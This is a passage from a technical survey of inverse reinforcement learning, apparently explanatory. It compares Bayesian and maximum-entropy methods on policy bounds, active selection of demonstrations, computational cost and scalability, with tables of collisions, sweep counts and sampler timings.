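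The bound is useful for choosing between policies, as Brown and Niekum showed in a simulated motorway experiment. They gave the method one demonstration, in which a car changed lanes at random but never hit anything, and used it to assess three policies. They also computed a simpler bound, the largest gap between the policy and the demonstration in any one feature expectation.

| Policy | Collisions | Feature-gap bound | Posterior bound |
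|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-gap bound ranks the safe policy last, because that policy stays in the right lane while the demonstration used all three. The posterior bound ranks the policies correctly because it uses the actions the driver chose in each situation, which show that the driver cared more about avoiding collisions than about lanes.

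### Choosing the next demonstration

An observer who knows what is still uncertain can ask for the most useful demonstrations. Suppose the observer wants to know how much the driver values scenery and can close the motorway for ten days, so that the driver has to choose between the scenic road and the back road each day. Under the normal approximation, these ten trips reduce the standard error of w₂ from 1.15 to about 0.62. Ten more ordinary trips would reduce it only to 0.82, and it would take about 25 ordinary trips to reach 0.62.

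Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) automated this kind of choice in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method samples rewards from the posterior, computes the policy for each, and queries the expert for the action to take in the state where those policies differ most. In one test, the expert moved along a line towards an unknown point at 0.15. The method queried positions 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, which is close to the efficient strategy of repeatedly halving the interval.

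On a 15 by 15 grid with one unknown goal, the active-learning method of Lopes and colleagues needed about a third as many samples as random questioning to reach the same accuracy. On a 10 by 10 grid where each state had its own unrelated reward, the method had no clear advantage. Lopes and colleagues explain that a question is much more valuable when its answer also gives information about other states, as it does when a few weights determine the whole reward.

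Later methods choose questions based on the policy's performance. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) looks for the questions that will most reduce Brown and Niekum's value at risk. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* chooses demonstrations by how much they are expected to reveal about whether the learned policy is good enough. It bounds the expected number of demonstrations needed to reach a given policy loss with high probability, and describes this as the first such guarantee for imperfect experts.

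In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner chooses the environment in which the expert will act. It first cycles through the available environments until its estimate is reliable, then picks the most informative one each time. The error when the learned reward is transferred among these environments falls roughly as 1/n. In tests, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward. It tracks uncertainty with confidence sets, so choosing informative environments doesn't always require sampling from a posterior.

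### Counting the planning problems

Planning usually takes the most computation, and the methods differ in how often they do it. For example, a problem might have a grid of 100 cells, four possible moves from each cell, ten features, and a horizon of 50 steps. Solving a planning problem, evaluating a policy, or making one backward or forward pass on this grid takes about 50 sweeps, where a sweep is one update of all 400 state-action pairs.

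| Method | Work per step | Steps | Total sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | Plan once, then find the policy's feature expectations | 30 | 3,000 |
| Maximum entropy | One backward and one forward pass | 100 | 10,000 |
| Policy matching | Plan once, then evaluate the policy once per feature | 100 | 55,000 |
| PolicyWalk | Evaluate the policy, and replan occasionally | 12,000 | 780,000 |

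The step counts are rough. Abbeel and Ng's experiments used about 30 iterations, and 100 is a plausible number of gradient steps. Lopes and colleagues report that PolicyWalk took about 12,000 samples on a grid of 100 states. The total for PolicyWalk assumes one sample in ten needs replanning, which takes three extra policy evaluations each time. Pirotta and Restelli's policy gradient method isn't in the table because it searches for the weights without planning.

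On this grid, the difference in computing time hardly matters, because a program that makes 100 million updates per second would finish PolicyWalk in about three seconds. If each planning problem instead required an hour of training for a simulated robot, feature matching would take 30 hours and maximum entropy at least 100. PolicyWalk would take 1,200 hours, or 50 days, for replanning alone.

Sampling accounts for most of the computation in Bayesian methods, but researchers can estimate uncertainty with less. After fitting the maximum-entropy weights, a researcher can estimate the Hessian by changing each weight slightly and recomputing the gradient. On this grid, that takes ten more gradients, or 1,000 sweeps, and gives approximate standard errors like those for the driver's weights. In a related shortcut, Lopes and colleagues took about 50 gradient steps to find the most probable reward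 and then drew 20 samples near it, which required solving 70 planning problems instead of 12,000. They warn that this could misrepresent a posterior with several separate peaks.

The number of states affects the methods differently. Snoswell and colleagues give the cost of their exact maximum-entropy algorithm as proportional to |S|²|A|L, where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and L the length of the longest demonstration. The number of states is squared because the formula allows every action to lead to every state. Doubling the width and height of a grid therefore multiplies the cost by 16, and in their timings the cost grew slightly faster than the formula predicts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) gives the cost as proportional to N·T·|A|·|S|, for N gradient steps and T sweeps per backward pass. This formula fits problems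 where each action leads to only a few states.

That paper also uses the economists' shortcut of reading differences in value directly from the expert's choices. The shortcut inverts one large matrix instead of planning repeatedly, and takes about |S|^2.4 + T·|A|·|S| operations. For the grid above, this is about 83,000 operations, compared with 2 million for 100 backward passes. With 10,000 states, however, the inversion alone takes about 4 billion operations, compared with only 200 million for the backward passes. According to the paper, the |S|^2.4 term can be avoided for linear rewards.

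### Measured times

Bajgar and colleagues timed the samplers on three grids. Because successive samples are correlated, they measured seconds per effective sample, the time needed to get as much information as one independent sample gives. The middle row shows PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the sampler ValueWalk also uses.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
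| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, drawing 1,000 effective samples would take about 68 hours with PolicyWalk, five hours with the improved version, and 13 minutes with ValueWalk. PolicyWalk's time grows roughly with the square of the number of states, rising 287-fold from the smallest grid to the largest as the number of states rises 16-fold. On the largest grid, most of the saving comes from better proposals and the rest from avoiding planning.

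Snoswell and colleagues' maximum-entropy model of Porto, with nearly 300,000 states, took about eight hours to train. But it had only 14 weights, while each cell in Bajgar and colleagues' grids had its own unknown reward. In Choi and Kim's tests, sampling took much longer to converge than their MAP method, and the gap was wider with 144 weights than with 36. Choi and Kim give no posterior means for their two largest problems, which had 576 and 1,024 weights. Reusing stored optimal policies made the MAP method 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

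Approximate methods are quicker still. On the three control tasks, AVRIL took one to five minutes, while ValueWalk took two to 19 hours. ValueWalk gave better predictions, so someone with few demonstrations and plenty of computing time might prefer it. Once trained, it chose an action in less than a millisecond.

### Do Bayesian methods work only on small problems?

Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian methods only in relatively simple environments, such as small problems with discrete states. They noted that maximum-entropy methods had already learned rewards from the pixels of grid worlds and scaled to simulated robots with continuous movements.

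If the remark means that Bayesian methods had not handled continuous states, it was already out of date. Chan and van der Schaar had tested AVRIL on the three control tasks in 2021. In 2009, Lopes and colleagues had used PolicyWalk on a task where an agent crosses a continuous square to reach a goal while avoiding a puddle. The reward depended on just six numbers, which gave the positions of the goal and the puddle and the size of the reward at each. Having so few unknowns made sampling practical even though there were infinitely many states.

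Bayesian methods still don't scale as well as maximum-entropy and gradient-based ones, and later work has only partly closed the gap. ValueWalk can sample in problems with continuous states, but it takes hours on tasks that are simple by robotics standards. It handles continuous actions by trying a fixed set of them, which works for one or two dimensions but becomes impractical for a robot with many joints. AVRIL is fast, but its posterior distribution is too narrow. In their 2026 paper on QVIRL, Bajgar and colleagues still describe their method as a step towards scaling Bayesian inference to higher-dimensional settings.

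The maximum-entropy methods that scaled up also lost some advantages. Guided cost learning, for example, does without the exact passes and usually the interpretable feature weights. Weights are easiest to interpret when the reward has a few known features, and in that case a posterior over the weights remains practical whenever planning is quick.
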